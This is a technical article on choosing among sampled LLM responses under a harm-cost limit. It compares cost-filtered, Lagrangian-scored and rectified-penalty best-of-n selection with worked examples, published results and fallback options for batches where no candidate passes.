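The number of undominated candidates depends on how strongly reward and cost conflict. If the two scores are unrelated and a batch is sorted from lowest cost to highest, the k-th candidate is undominated only if its reward is the highest so far, which has probability 1/k. A batch of twenty then has 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/20 undominated candidates on average, or about 3.6. If higher reward always comes with higher cost, all twenty are undominated. If one candidate has both the highest reward and the lowest cost, both rules return it as long as its cost is at most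 d.

### Why no weight selects C

The cost filter is a vertical line on the plot at cost d, and it returns the highest candidate on or to the left of that line. Points with the same Lagrangian score s lie on the line r = s + λc, which has slope λ. Raising s moves this line up without changing its slope, and the Lagrangian rule returns the last candidate the line touches.

The last candidate touched is always on the upper convex hull, the outline a taut string would make if stretched over the top of the points. Because λ is never negative, only the rising part of the outline matters. In this batch, that part is the straight segment from D to A, which gains 5 units of reward over 6 units of cost. Its slope, 5/6, is the value of λ at which the choice switches from A to D.

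C is below this segment, which has a height of 6.92 at C's cost of −0.5, while C's reward is 5. Suppose we choose A with probability 7/12 and D with probability 5/12. The average cost is the same as C's and the average reward is 6.92, so the average Lagrangian score is 1.92 higher than C's at every λ. At least one of A and D must score as high as that average, so Lagrangian-scored selection never chooses C.

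No weight λ selects C, because the step from D to C gains less reward per unit of cost (0.29) than the step from C to A (1.6). If C's reward were 7 instead of 5, the two rates would be 0.86 and 0.80, and any λ between them would select C. An operator who had set λ to 1 would still get D.

Lagrangian-scored selection picks the candidate with the highest reward at λ = 0 and the one with the lowest cost when λ is high enough. Any undominated candidates that no weight can select must lie between these two. In a batch of twenty with unrelated reward and cost scores, about 1.65 undominated candidates lie between them on average, so on average at most that many cannot be selected at any λ.

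The cost filter can return any undominated candidate if d is set to that candidate's cost. Multi-objective optimisation has the same two methods under other names. The weighted-sum method, like Lagrangian scoring, combines the objectives into one score and misses undominated options that lie below the hull. The ε-constraint method, like the cost filter, maximises one objective while limiting the others, and it can reach those options.

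*The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) bounds how much more reward the best random mix of options can give than the best single option, when the mix's average cost and the single option's cost must be within the same limit. The paper is about choosing which measurements to acquire before making a prediction, but the argument applies to any finite set of options with a value and a cost. The mix is never worse, and its advantage is at most the difference in value between the two hull points on either side of the limit.

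For the batch of five with a limit of 0, the best single option is C, with a reward of 5. The best mix is the two-to-one mix of A and D from the previous section, with an average reward of 7.33. The gap is 2.33, and the bound on it is A's reward minus D's, which is 5. The bound is much smaller in a batch with many hull candidates close to the limit. According to the paper, λ belongs to the problem with the average limit, and the hard limit is a different problem unless the gap is zero.

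### Every Lagrangian choice matches some threshold

The cost filter can reproduce any choice that the Lagrangian score makes in a single batch. Suppose the Lagrangian score selects candidate i at some λ, and set the threshold d to that candidate's own cost, cᵢ. Let j be any other candidate that passes this threshold, so that cⱼ ≤ cᵢ. Since i has the highest Lagrangian score:

rᵢ − λcᵢ ≥ rⱼ − λcⱼ

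Rearranging gives rᵢ − rⱼ ≥ λ(cᵢ − cⱼ). The right-hand side is zero or positive, so rᵢ is at least rⱼ. Candidate i therefore has the highest reward, possibly tied, of all the candidates that pass, which makes it a best choice for the cost filter.

Hugh Everett proved a general version of this result in 1963, in a paper on using Lagrange multipliers to allocate resources. His theorem does not require smooth functions or a convex set of options. Any solution found with a multiplier also solves the constrained problem whose limit equals the amount of resource that solution uses. Everett also discussed gaps, which are limits whose solutions no multiplier can find, and C is in such a gap.

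The matching threshold varies between batches because it depends on which candidate wins. In the batch of five, λ = 1 selects D, and the filter returns D for any d from −4 to just below −0.5. At the same λ, the matching threshold for another batch might be 2. A fixed λ therefore works like a threshold that is higher in batches where extra cost brings more reward.

### Sharing one budget between prompts

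An example with two prompts shows what the moving threshold does. For prompt 1, candidate F has a reward of 4 and a cost of −3, and candidate G has a reward of 5 and a cost of −1. For prompt 2, candidate H has a reward of 3 and a cost of −1, and candidate J has a reward of 9 and a cost of 2.

With d = 0, the cost filter returns G and H. Their average reward is 4 and their average cost is −1.

With λ = 1, F scores 7 against 6 for G, and J scores 7 against 4 for H. Lagrangian-scored selection therefore picks F and J, with an average reward of 6.5 and an average cost of −0.5. The average cost is within a budget of 0, but the cost of the response to prompt 2 is above the filter's threshold.

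No single threshold d makes the filter return both F and J, because it returns F only if d is at least −3 and below −1, and J only if d is at least 2. No single weight λ reproduces the filter's choices of G and H either, because the Lagrangian score prefers G to F only when λ is below 0.5, and H to J only when λ is above 2.

The extra reward has two sources, which can be separated using a third rule that falls between the other two. This rule can choose at random between candidates, as long as the average cost for each prompt is at most 0.

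| Limit | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average reward | Average cost | Responses above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every response at most 0 (cost filter) | G | H | 4 | −1 | none |
| Average for each prompt at most 0 | G | J one time in three, otherwise H | 5 | −0.5 | one in six |
| Average over both prompts at most 0 (λ = 1) | F | J | 6.5 | −0.5 | one in two |

Allowing J some of the time on prompt 2 raises the average reward from 4 to 5. Letting the two prompts share a budget raises it to 6.5 with no change in average cost. The Lagrangian score offsets J's cost by selecting the lower-cost F instead of G for prompt 1. The user who sent prompt 1 therefore gets a less helpful answer, although G was already within the threshold, so that the user who sent prompt 2 can be given a harmful one.

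J wins because its reward is 6 points higher than H's. If its reward were only 2 points higher, λ = 1 would select H. The Lagrangian score therefore allows high-cost responses mainly when the reward model rates the harmful answer as much more helpful than the alternatives. This is reasonable for some prompts, such as a question about medicines where the cost model assigns a high cost because of the topic and every low-cost answer is evasive. But in the *Safe RLHF* example where a user asks how to become a serial killer, the detailed answer also has the higher helpfulness score. If the cost model scores that answer above d, the cost filter rejects it regardless of its reward.

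### When harms can be averaged

An average limit makes sense when the operator cares about total harm and each unit of cost represents about the same amount of harm. Mild rudeness, an unnecessary stereotype or a slightly careless tone may fit this description if the responses affect many people a little. Unlike a fixed cutoff, an average limit can allow somewhat more of this harm where the gain in helpfulness is large and less elsewhere, which can leave users better off overall.

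Averaging is hard to justify when a single response can do serious damage. An especially harmless answer to one user does not offset instructions that help another user hurt someone. The people harmed may not be the people who benefit, and some injuries can't be reversed. A law or contract may also forbid a type of response outright, and then the operator has to meet the limit every time.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Suppose 99 out of 100 responses have a cost of −4 and the other has a cost of 10. The average is −3.86, which is within a budget of −3. The share of responses with a cost of 10 could rise to one in fourteen before the average reached −3.

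Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) address this concern for training in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, which came before their paper on the Lagrangian score. They argue that training should compare the model's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Their goal is first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model should be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given cost. In practice they relax this requirement by measuring the gap between the two distributions at each quantile and training the model to make the total gap in its favour large enough.

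An operator can give some quantiles more weight than others. Equal weights target the average cost, while putting all the weight on the most harmful responses targets the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost of a chosen worst fraction. In the example of 100 responses, the CVaR for the worst 1% is 10, although the overall average is −3.86. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that a medical service may need to tolerate almost no harmful responses, while a general assistant can accept more.

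In one of their experiments, ranking models by average cost and by the cost of their worst responses gave opposite results. They trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and compared them with the same model trained by *Safe RLHF*. The CVaR version had a higher average cost than the *Safe RLHF* version but lower costs among its worst responses. The cost model rated 97% of the CVaR version's responses as safe, compared with 93% for the *Safe RLHF* version, so an operator who looked only at average cost would have picked the version with more unsafe responses.

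The safer version also lost to *Safe RLHF* more often on reward. The cost model that rated safety was also used in training. On HarmBench, a separate set of harmful requests, GPT-4o-mini judged the CVaR version less harmful on 28.6% of prompts and more harmful on 24.9%, with ties on the rest. The results varied between training runs by more than this difference, so the independent test doesn't show a clear advantage. These results come from trained models, and the effect sizes may not carry over to choosing among candidates from a fixed model.

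The cost filter limits the cost of each response, so it also limits the average cost of the worst 1% of responses, or of any other fraction, without needing any of these methods. The Lagrangian score sets no such limit, because a large enough reward can outweigh any finite cost.

The cost scale itself causes another problem for averaging. If the cost model was trained as in *Safe RLHF*, σ(c) is the probability that a response is harmful, and it does not rise in a straight line with c. These three reductions in cost show the difference:

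| Change in cost | Reduction | Probability of harm before | Probability of harm after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to −1 | 3 | 88% | 27% |
| −1 to −4 | 3 | 27% | 2% |
| −5 to −8 | 3 | 0.7% | 0.03% |

The Lagrangian score gives all three the same credit of 3λ. With λ = 1, it would favor a response with a cost of −8 over one with a cost of −5 even if the reward were 2 points lower, although the response with a cost of −5 was already very unlikely to be harmful. For the two prompts above, the same formula gives the filter's choices, G and H, a 27% chance of harm each. The choices with λ = 1, F and J, have a 5% and an 88% chance, which average 46% even though the pair meets the average cost budget of 0.

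An operator could apply λ to σ(c) instead of c, which would turn the average budget into a limit on the expected share of harmful responses. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) takes a related approach for AI agents that spend money or computation on a task. According to the paper, a penalty on cost sets one trade-off between success and spending but does not directly control how often an agent overspends, so its method limits the probability of exceeding the budget. Counting violations this way removes the credit for making safe responses even safer, but it treats a slightly harmful response and a disastrous one as equally bad.

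### Experiments that compare the two rules

The cost filter gives the highest reward of any rule that keeps to the threshold, and the Lagrangian score gives the highest average reward at its average cost. Each rule will therefore score best on its own measure if an experiment uses the same scoring models to select responses and to evaluate them. The experiment can show how large the differences are, but we need independent judgements of helpfulness and harm to find out which responses people would prefer.

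No published experiment appears to run both rules on the same stored candidates and judge the results independently. The closest is by Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. They propose InferenceGuard, which generates a response in blocks and keeps the most promising partial responses at each step. They compare it with baselines that include best-of-n with a Lagrangian score and a "safety-augmented" best-of-n.

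The augmentation tracks how much of a safety budget remains and gives a large fixed penalty to any response that uses it up. If the penalty is larger than any difference in reward, ranking complete responses this way returns the most helpful response within the budget if one exists, just as the cost filter does. Ji and colleagues tested the methods on prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset with two base models: Alpaca-7B, which had no safety training, and a version of Beaver-7B, which did. They set the budget at a total cost of 10 per response and measured the percentage of responses that stayed within it.

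Ji and colleagues found that the Lagrangian methods could have a reasonable average cost but did not keep every response within the budget. They were also too conservative on answers that were already safe, which lowered their rewards. InferenceGuard kept 91.04% of responses within the budget with Alpaca-7B and 100% with Beaver-7B, and safety-augmented best-of-n and beam search came next.

In the batch of five, choosing either A or D is an error at a threshold of 0. A exceeds the limit, and D has a lower cost than C but one point less reward, even though C's cost was already acceptable. Over many prompts, selecting with a single λ will produce both kinds of error.

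The measure of success favours the augmented rule because it counts how many individual responses stay within a budget, while the Lagrangian score is designed to limit average cost. The result also depends on λ. At a very high λ, best-of-n with the Lagrangian score returns the lowest-cost candidate in each batch, so it meets the budget whenever any candidate does. The failure to satisfy the limit therefore applies only to the weights tested. Raising λ enough would have fixed it wherever a candidate met the budget, but would have reduced reward further.

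*Safety Game* applied a combined risk limit to a random mix of answers to a single prompt. This limit did better than a cost filter in human judgements, but it did not use one λ for all prompts, so the result can't be attributed to the Lagrangian score.

Neither of the two papers that study these rules most directly compares one rule with the other. Chittepu and colleagues compare best-of-20 at their chosen λ with best-of-20 at λ = 0 and at a higher λ, with methods that steer each token, and with models trained for safety. Their baselines do not include a cost filter. Wachi and colleagues compare the cost filter with a random choice among feasible candidates and with a more cautious way of sampling from them, but not with a Lagrangian score.

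Wachi and colleagues' data would suit a direct comparison of the two rules. They stored 256 responses to each of 893 prompts and gave every selection method the same candidates. The Lagrangian score could be computed from a reward and a safety score for each stored response, without generating new ones. But all the prompts are harmful requests, so testing whether the Lagrangian score is too cautious on safe answers would also require ordinary prompts.

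The choice of judge could hide a real difference. Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate the helpfulness and harmlessness of responses to 1,024 test prompts. For best-of-20, both ratings stayed almost the same whether λ was zero, at its chosen value or higher, although scores from separate reward and cost models changed clearly. Across all methods and weights, GPT-4o-mini's two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the reward and cost scores. Chittepu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness into one judgement of quality. Alternatively, the changes in reward and cost scores may have been too small to matter to an outside judge. Human ratings of the same responses, with separate questions about help and harm, could distinguish between these explanations.

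## Penalising only the cost above the threshold

The cost filter discards a candidate however narrowly it fails, and the Lagrangian score keeps giving credit for lower cost even when a candidate is already well below the threshold. A third rule charges only for the part of the cost above d:

rectified score: return the candidate with the largest rᵢ − λ·max(cᵢ − d, 0), where λ ≥ 0

The subtracted term is the rectified penalty. It is zero for every feasible candidate, so feasible candidates compete on reward alone, as they do under the cost filter. An infeasible candidate can still win, but it loses λ units of reward for each unit of cost above d. These are the scores for the batch of five at d = 0:

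| λ | A | B | C | D | E | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | A |
| 3 | 3 | −2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | C |

A scores 9 − 2λ and C always scores 5, so the rule returns A when λ is below 2 and C when it is above 2. It never returns D, because D's cost of −4 no longer raises its score. At λ = 1, the rectified score returns A, the cost filter returns C and the Lagrangian score returns D.

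The cost filter and the Lagrangian score are both limiting cases of the rectified score. On the plot of reward against cost, candidates with equal rectified scores lie on a line that is flat up to d and then rises with slope λ. As λ grows, the rising part approaches the cost filter's vertical line. If d is below every cost in the batch, every candidate is on the rising part of its line, and the rectified score ranks candidates exactly as the Lagrangian score does.

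### How large the weight must be

Let b be the feasible candidate with the highest reward. An infeasible candidate i scores lower than b when rᵢ − λ(cᵢ − d) < r_b, which rearranges to

λ > (rᵢ − r_b) / (cᵢ − d)

The rule makes the same choice as the cost filter whenever λ exceeds the largest of these ratios over all infeasible candidates. In the batch of five, the ratio is 4/2 = 2 for A and 2/3 for B, so the critical weight is 2.

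In optimisation theory, a penalty is exact when a finite weight is enough to solve the constrained problem. Feasible candidates have no penalty, so for any λ the highest rectified score in a batch is an upper bound on the best feasible reward. In the batch of five, this bound falls to C's reward of 5 at λ = 2. If the penalty were λ(c − d) for every candidate, as in the Lagrangian method, the lowest bound would be 7.33, leaving a gap of 2.33. *Exact penalty functions and global saddle points of augmented Lagrangians* (2025) shows that a penalty can be exact only if this gap is zero. *The Augmented Lagrangian Methods* (2025) describes a related result by Boland and Eberhard that, for problems with integer variables, a finite penalty weight closes the gap when the set of options is finite.

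Every finite batch has a critical weight, but no single λ is high enough for all batches. If A's cost were 0.1 instead of 2, the critical weight would be 40, and at a cost of 0.01 it would be 400. With λ = 3 and a cost of 0.1, A would score 8.7 and beat C. Choosing A is sensible if the threshold is a rough line between acceptable and unacceptable responses, since it gains 4 units of reward for a very small excess, but it is wrong if the threshold is a strict limit.

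In an infeasible batch, the rule ranks candidates in the same order as the Lagrangian score, so a high enough λ selects the candidate with the lowest cost. At d = −5, for example, the rule returns D for any λ above 5/6, while the cost filter returns no candidate. A system that uses a fallback when no candidate is feasible must therefore also compare the selected candidate's cost with d.

An operator who wants the behaviour of a very large λ can get it by sorting candidates by max(c − d, 0) and breaking ties by reward, without choosing a value for λ.

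### What a finite weight guarantees

Pandit and colleagues propose this selection rule as an addition to their training method, CS-RLHF. They assume that every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. They claim that, for any positive ε, if a batch contains a feasible candidate and λ is at least R_max/ε, the selected response has a cost of at most d + ε.

Their proof is by contradiction. If the selected response had a cost above d + ε, its score would be below R_max − λε, and therefore below 0. They argue that a feasible candidate scores at least 0, so it would have been selected instead. But a feasible candidate's score is its reward, which can be negative under their assumption.

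In one counterexample, R_max = 10, d = 0, ε = 1 and λ = 10. One candidate is feasible and has a reward of −8, so it scores −8. The other has a reward of 9 and a cost of 1.5, so it scores 9 − 15 = −6 and is selected, although its cost is above the claimed limit of 1.

The guarantee holds if the reward range Δ, the highest possible reward minus the lowest, replaces R_max. The selected candidate i scores at least as high as the best feasible candidate b, so λ·max(cᵢ − d, 0) ≤ rᵢ − r_b ≤ Δ. Its cost is therefore at most d + Δ/λ. With rewards between −R_max and R_max, Δ can be as large as 2R_max, so the required weight can double. In the counterexample, λ = 20 lowers the infeasible candidate's score to −21, and the feasible one is selected.

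The bound on excess cost is weak at moderate weights. Pandit and colleagues used λ = 20 in training, with a cost model that gives scores between 0 and 1. If rewards span 10 units, that weight allows an excess of 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 the bound permits every possible cost. Limiting the excess to 0.01 would take a weight of 1,000.

A Lagrangian method with a fixed weight can also offer this kind of guarantee when choosing among candidates, although Pandit and colleagues say it can't. If candidate i has the highest Lagrangian score in a batch with a feasible candidate j, then λ(cᵢ − cⱼ) ≤ rᵢ − rⱼ ≤ Δ. Since cⱼ is at most d, cᵢ is again at most d + Δ/λ.

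The difference between the two rules is easier to see after rewriting the rectified score:

r − λ·max(c − d, 0) = (r − λc) + λ·min(c, d)

The last term is λd for every infeasible candidate and lower for any candidate with a cost below d, so it removes the credit that the Lagrangian score gives for costs below the threshold. Apart from ties, when the two rules disagree at the same λ, the rectified score selects a response with a higher cost and a higher reward. At λ = 3, for example, it selects C and the Lagrangian score selects D. The rectified penalty gains reward from responses that were already acceptable, but it does not lower measured cost at a given λ.

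Pandit and colleagues also describe a softmax version, intended to be less sensitive to scoring errors. It applies soft best-of-n to the rectified score, but multiplies the score by β instead of dividing by it, so a larger β favours the top candidate more strongly. This version loses the guarantee because infeasible candidates can still be selected. In the batch of five with λ = 3 and β = 1, it returns C 61% of the time, D 22%, and the infeasible A about 8%. Raising λ to 20 makes the chance of returning A negligible.

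### Rectifying before or after averaging

A rectified penalty can apply to each response or to an average over responses. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two responses whose costs are −10 and 5. Their average is −2.5, so rectifying the average at a threshold of 0 gives no penalty. Rectifying each cost first gives 0 and 5, which average 2.5. The average of the rectified costs is zero only if every response meets the threshold.

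Peng and colleagues tested the difference in training. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half its responses were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer, while training with rectified costs reduced the number of unsafe responses.

In training, Pandit and colleagues apply the penalty only when the average cost of a batch exceeds d, but at selection they rectify each candidate's cost separately. The average of rectified costs is never below the rectified average, so their selection rule is stricter than their training objective.

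In the earlier example with two prompts, the Lagrangian score at λ = 1 gave the first user the less helpful F to offset the high cost of J. The rectified score returns G to the first user at every λ, because F's lower cost earns no credit. For the second prompt, however, the rectified score switches from the harmful J to H only at λ = 3, while the Lagrangian score switches at λ = 2.

### Human judgements of the selected responses

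According to Pandit and colleagues, their approach gives over 90% safe responses with ten candidates per prompt, compared with 60% for *Safe RLHF*. The figures come from 80 prompts, with a human expert reviewing the selected responses:

| Expert's judgement | Candidates from the *Safe RLHF* model | Candidates from the CS-RLHF model |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 49 (61%) | 76 (95%) |
| Helpful | 76 (95%) | 73 (91%) |
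| Safe and helpful | 44 (55%) | 73 (91%) |

Both columns use the rectified score to choose among the ten candidates, but a different fine-tuned model wrote the candidates in each. The test therefore compares two training methods, not two selection rules. Comparing the rules would have required applying a Lagrangian score or a cost filter to the same candidates.

The gap between the models also appeared without selection. In another test, Pandit and colleagues generated one response per prompt, and people judged 64.0% of the *Safe RLHF* model's responses safe, compared with 93.6% of the CS-RLHF model's. The prompts were a different sample, but these figures are so close to the 61% and 95% with selection from ten candidates that selection may have added very little.

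The single-response test also varied the cost model and the training penalty separately. Pandit and colleagues repeated it on JailbreakBench, a public set of 200 prompts written to get around safety training. The table gives the share of responses that people judged safe:

| Cost model in training | Penalty in training | Their own prompts | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safe RLHF* | Lagrangian | 64.0% | 57.0% |
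| *Safe RLHF* | Rectified | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Lagrangian | 75.3% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified | 93.6% | 91.5% |

Switching to the rectified penalty raised the safe share by 6 to 21 percentage points. However, the Lagrangian versions adjusted λ during training and the rectified versions kept it fixed, so part of the gain may come from how λ was set. The gain also may not carry over to selection, where the rectified score never selects a response with a lower measured cost than the Lagrangian score does at the same λ.

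High weights also have different effects in training and selection. When Pandit and colleagues trained with λ = 30, every response fell in the safe region, but many had low rewards because the model became too cautious. In a fixed batch, a very high λ can only rule out the infeasible candidates, so the rule still returns the most helpful feasible one.

### A fixed penalty for exceeding the budget

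InferenceGuard, the block-by-block method of Ji and colleagues, applies its large fixed penalty during generation. It scores each partial response by expected reward until the accumulated cost uses up the safety budget, then replaces the reward with the penalty.

This penalty is the same whether a response exceeds the budget by a little or a lot. If every candidate exceeds it, they all receive the same score, whereas the rectified score would still rank the lowest-cost candidate first.

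Ji and colleagues prove that with an infinite penalty, an optimal policy stays within the budget with probability one, provided that some policy can avoid the penalty altogether. If the optimal policy had any chance of exceeding the budget, its expected penalty would be infinite. The proof also assumes that costs are never negative, so the remaining budget can never increase.

In practice, InferenceGuard uses a finite penalty and a limited search. In the main tests, it samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens at each step and keeps the best quarter. If none is within the budget, it samples once more, blocking each token from the failed attempts at the position where it appeared. An optional critic, a network with about 0.7 billion weights, predicts whether a partial response will finish within the budget.

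The table compares InferenceGuard with best-of-200 and with a 128-candidate beam search, which also extends the most promising partial responses. Each baseline has a Lagrangian version with λ = 5 and a safety-augmented version with the fixed penalty:

| Base model | Method | Average reward | Average cost | Within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Single response | 6.15 | 1.33 | 29.5% |
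| Alpaca-7B | Best-of-200, Lagrangian | 5.25 | −0.72 | 54.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Best-of-200, fixed penalty | 7.51 | 0.67 | 60.1% |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, Lagrangian | 6.58 | −1.02 | 50.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | Beam search, fixed penalty | 8.29 | 0.64 | 58.9% |
| Alpaca-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 6.81 | −1.01 | 91.0% |
| Beaver-7B | Single response | 5.83 | −2.89 | 75.9% |
| Beaver-7B | Best-of-200, Lagrangian | 6.61 | −3.62 | 85.8% |
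| Beaver-7B | Best-of-200, fixed penalty | 9.01 | −2.98 | 97.8% |
| Beaver-7B | Beam search, Lagrangian | 8.63 | −4.21 | 87.4% |
| Beaver-7B | Beam search, fixed penalty | 10.31 | −2.94 | 97.4% |
| Beaver-7B | InferenceGuard with critic | 10.27 | −2.94 | 100% |

In all four pairs, the fixed penalty gave a higher reward and kept more responses within the budget, even though its average cost was higher. Raising the Lagrangian weight λ did not help much. For best-of-500 on Alpaca-7B, doubling λ to 10 raised the share of responses within the budget from 52.2% to 54.0% and lowered the average reward from 6.04 to 5.51.

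Beam search with the same penalty did much worse than InferenceGuard on Alpaca-7B, so InferenceGuard's lead must come from its search. Even without the critic, InferenceGuard kept 88.1% of responses within the budget, compared with 58.9% for beam search.

The average costs are hard to reconcile with the budget of 10. For the Lagrangian best-of-200 on Alpaca-7B, 46% of responses exceeded the budget, yet the average cost was −0.72. If both figures measured the same quantity, the other responses would need an average cost below −9. More likely, the budget applies to a running total over the response, while the average cost is calculated from a single final score for each response. If so, the Lagrangian baselines may have been lowering a different quantity from the one the budget limits, so even a very high λ might not have kept their responses within budget.

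## When no candidate meets the threshold

The cost filter has nothing to return when every candidate in a batch costs more than d. Each candidate fails independently with probability 1 − q, so for a single prompt:

probability of an infeasible batch = (1 − q)ⁿ

With q = 0.05 and n = 20, the chance that no candidate meets the threshold is about 36%. Reducing it to 1% takes log(0.01)/log(1 − q) candidates, or roughly 4.6/q when q is small.

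| Pass rate q | Infeasible batches at n = 20 | Candidates needed to get below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% | 7 |
| 0.3 | 0.08% | 13 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 44 |
| 0.05 | 36% | 90 |
| 0.01 | 82% | 459 |

An operator who puts the average pass rate into this formula will expect too few infeasible batches. For n of 2 or more, (1 − q)ⁿ is a convex function of q: it rises faster as q falls than it drops as q grows. Jensen's inequality says that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so over prompts with different pass rates:

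E[(1 − q)ⁿ] ≥ (1 − E[q])ⁿ

The share of batches with no feasible candidate can depend heavily on how q, the probability that a candidate meets the threshold, varies across prompts. If every prompt has q = 0.3, 0.08% of batches of twenty are infeasible. If half the prompts have q = 0.59 and the other half q = 0.01, the average is still 0.3, but 41% of batches are infeasible, nearly all of them from the second half.

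An experiment by Wachi and colleagues shows the same effect in real data. To check their main results, they replaced Llama Guard 3 with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, and counted how often the filter abstained because it had no response to return. It abstained 14.24% of the time with one candidate per prompt. With 256 candidates, it still abstained on nine of the 714 test prompts (1.26%), which would almost never happen if every prompt had the same 14.24% failure rate. A prompt with no passes in 256 attempts probably has a pass rate below about 1.2%. Infeasible batches come mostly from a small group of difficult prompts, so it is safer to count them on a sample of real traffic than to calculate their frequency from an average failure rate.

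### What the system can return instead

A batch can be infeasible for two reasons. The user may have asked for something harmful that the base model tends to provide, in which case a refusal is the right answer. Or the cost model may react to the topic and give a high cost to every reasonable answer, so that refusing turns away a user who meant no harm. The scores look the same in both cases, so the operator has to choose a fallback without knowing which one applies.

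| Fallback | Extra work | What it promises | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | None | A cost the operator can check in advance | No help for the user |
| More samples | About 1/q generations on average | Cost at most d, if a candidate passes | Slow, and may never succeed, when q is low |
| Least costly candidate | None | An answer, but no limit on its cost | Returns a response that the filter rejected |
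| Resampling with a safer instruction | Up to n generations | Cost at most d, if a candidate passes | Answers may be vague, or refusals |
| Passing the case to a person | Staff time | A judgement that doesn't rely on the scoring models | Delay and expense |

**A fixed refusal** is the most predictable of these options and takes the least compute. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh add one to every set of candidates and define it as an answer with no useful information and no risk. Their method can therefore always stay within the risk limit by putting all its probability on the refusal. The system also returns the refusal if the optimisation software fails.

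The drawback of using a refusal as the fallback is over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", an ordinary programming question, and notes that safety training meant to make models refuse harmful prompts often makes them refuse more harmless ones too. Text models have improved on the older tests of this problem, which *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) found close to saturated. Models that take audio input are further behind. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless queries and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. These tests cover only the models, but a cost filter that falls back to a refusal can refuse even when the base model would have answered, so an operator should run such tests on the whole system.

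The wording of a refusal also affects how people rate it. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 people in the United States to imagine an innocent or a malicious reason for asking a question and then to rate the reply. Participants liked full answers best, even when the imagined motive was malicious, so the ratings measure satisfaction and not safety. Among the refusals, they rated a flat "I can't answer that" worst. They preferred replies that gave general information without usable details, which lowered their ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did. These replies were deliberately vague and gave no sign that anything was being withheld, which some operators may consider misleading. Such replies also have to fit the question, so operators can't use a fixed text.

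**Drawing more samples** may produce a feasible candidate without changing the threshold. If q is 0.05, a second batch of twenty reduces the chance of having no feasible candidate from 36% to 13%, and a third reduces it to 5%. But the operator usually doesn't know q, and an infeasible batch is evidence that it is low. In the example where half the prompts have q = 0.59 and half have q = 0.01, a prompt whose first batch fails almost certainly has q = 0.01, so its next batch has about an 82% chance of failing too.

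Returning the lowest-cost candidate is reasonable only when the threshold is a rough guide. With a cost model trained as in *Safe RLHF*, a response with a cost score of 0.5 has a 62% chance of being harmful, even if every other candidate scores higher. An operator can limit the damage by setting a second, higher threshold that the fallback's score must stay below.

**A safer instruction** changes the distribution that the candidates come from, which more samples alone can't do. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) contains an example that repeats the relevant safety policies and tells the model to decide whether to refuse, comply, or "safe-complete" (give as much of the answer as is safe). The filter then checks the new candidates as usual. If the instruction raises q from 0.05 to 0.3, the chance that both batches fail is about 0.03%. About 36% of prompts need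 the second batch, so the method adds an average of about seven generations per prompt.

That calculation assumes the instruction works as intended, which it may not. In *AOR-Bench*, telling a model to scrutinise requests increased refusals for some models, but for others it made little difference or even reduced refusals in some categories. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused harmless requests more often when the prompt invoked legal authority. An operator therefore has to measure both the new pass rate and how many of the passing candidates are just refusals. Another option is to vary the instructions from the start. To test over-refusal, Nguyen and Tran-Thanh generated candidates with four system prompts, ranging from cautious to helpful, so that the selection rule had real alternatives to choose from.

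Unlike the automatic fallbacks, a person can recognise that the cost model has misjudged a harmless question. But if one prompt in a hundred gives an infeasible batch, a service with 10,000 prompts a day sends its staff 100 cases a day, so human review suits services where the stakes are high or the volume is low.

### The Lagrangian score gives no warning

Lagrangian-scored selection always returns a candidate. For example, suppose the threshold is d = 0 and a batch has three candidates with rewards and costs P (6, 1), Q (8, 4) and R (2, 0.5). No candidate passes the cost filter, so cost-filtered best-of-n uses its fallback. At λ = 1, the Lagrangian scores are 5 for P, 4 for Q and 1.5 for R, so Lagrangian-scored selection returns P.

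The winning score doesn't show that the batch had no acceptable response, because a harmless candidate with a reward of 3 and a cost of −2 would also score 5. Changing λ doesn't help either, because the rule returns Q when λ is below 2/3, P when it is between 2/3 and 8, and R when it is above 8, and all three exceed the threshold. A budget on average cost allows the rule to return P, because low costs on other prompts can offset P's cost.

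An operator can add the warning without extra scoring, because the system has already scored every candidate's cost. The batch is infeasible exactly when the lowest of those costs is above d. Checking only the selected candidate's cost isn't enough, since the Lagrangian score can select a candidate with a cost above d even when a feasible one exists.

Another way to let the rule abstain is to add a refusal to the batch. Suppose the scoring models give it a reward of 1 and a cost of −3, so that its Lagrangian score is 1 + 3λ:

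| λ | P | Q | R | Refusal | Returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.75 | 2.5 | Q |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 | P |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 5.5 | Refusal |

The refusal scores higher than P when λ is above 1.25, because 1 + 3λ then exceeds 6 − λ. It also gives every batch a low-cost option, which can make it possible to meet an average budget that no λ could meet otherwise.

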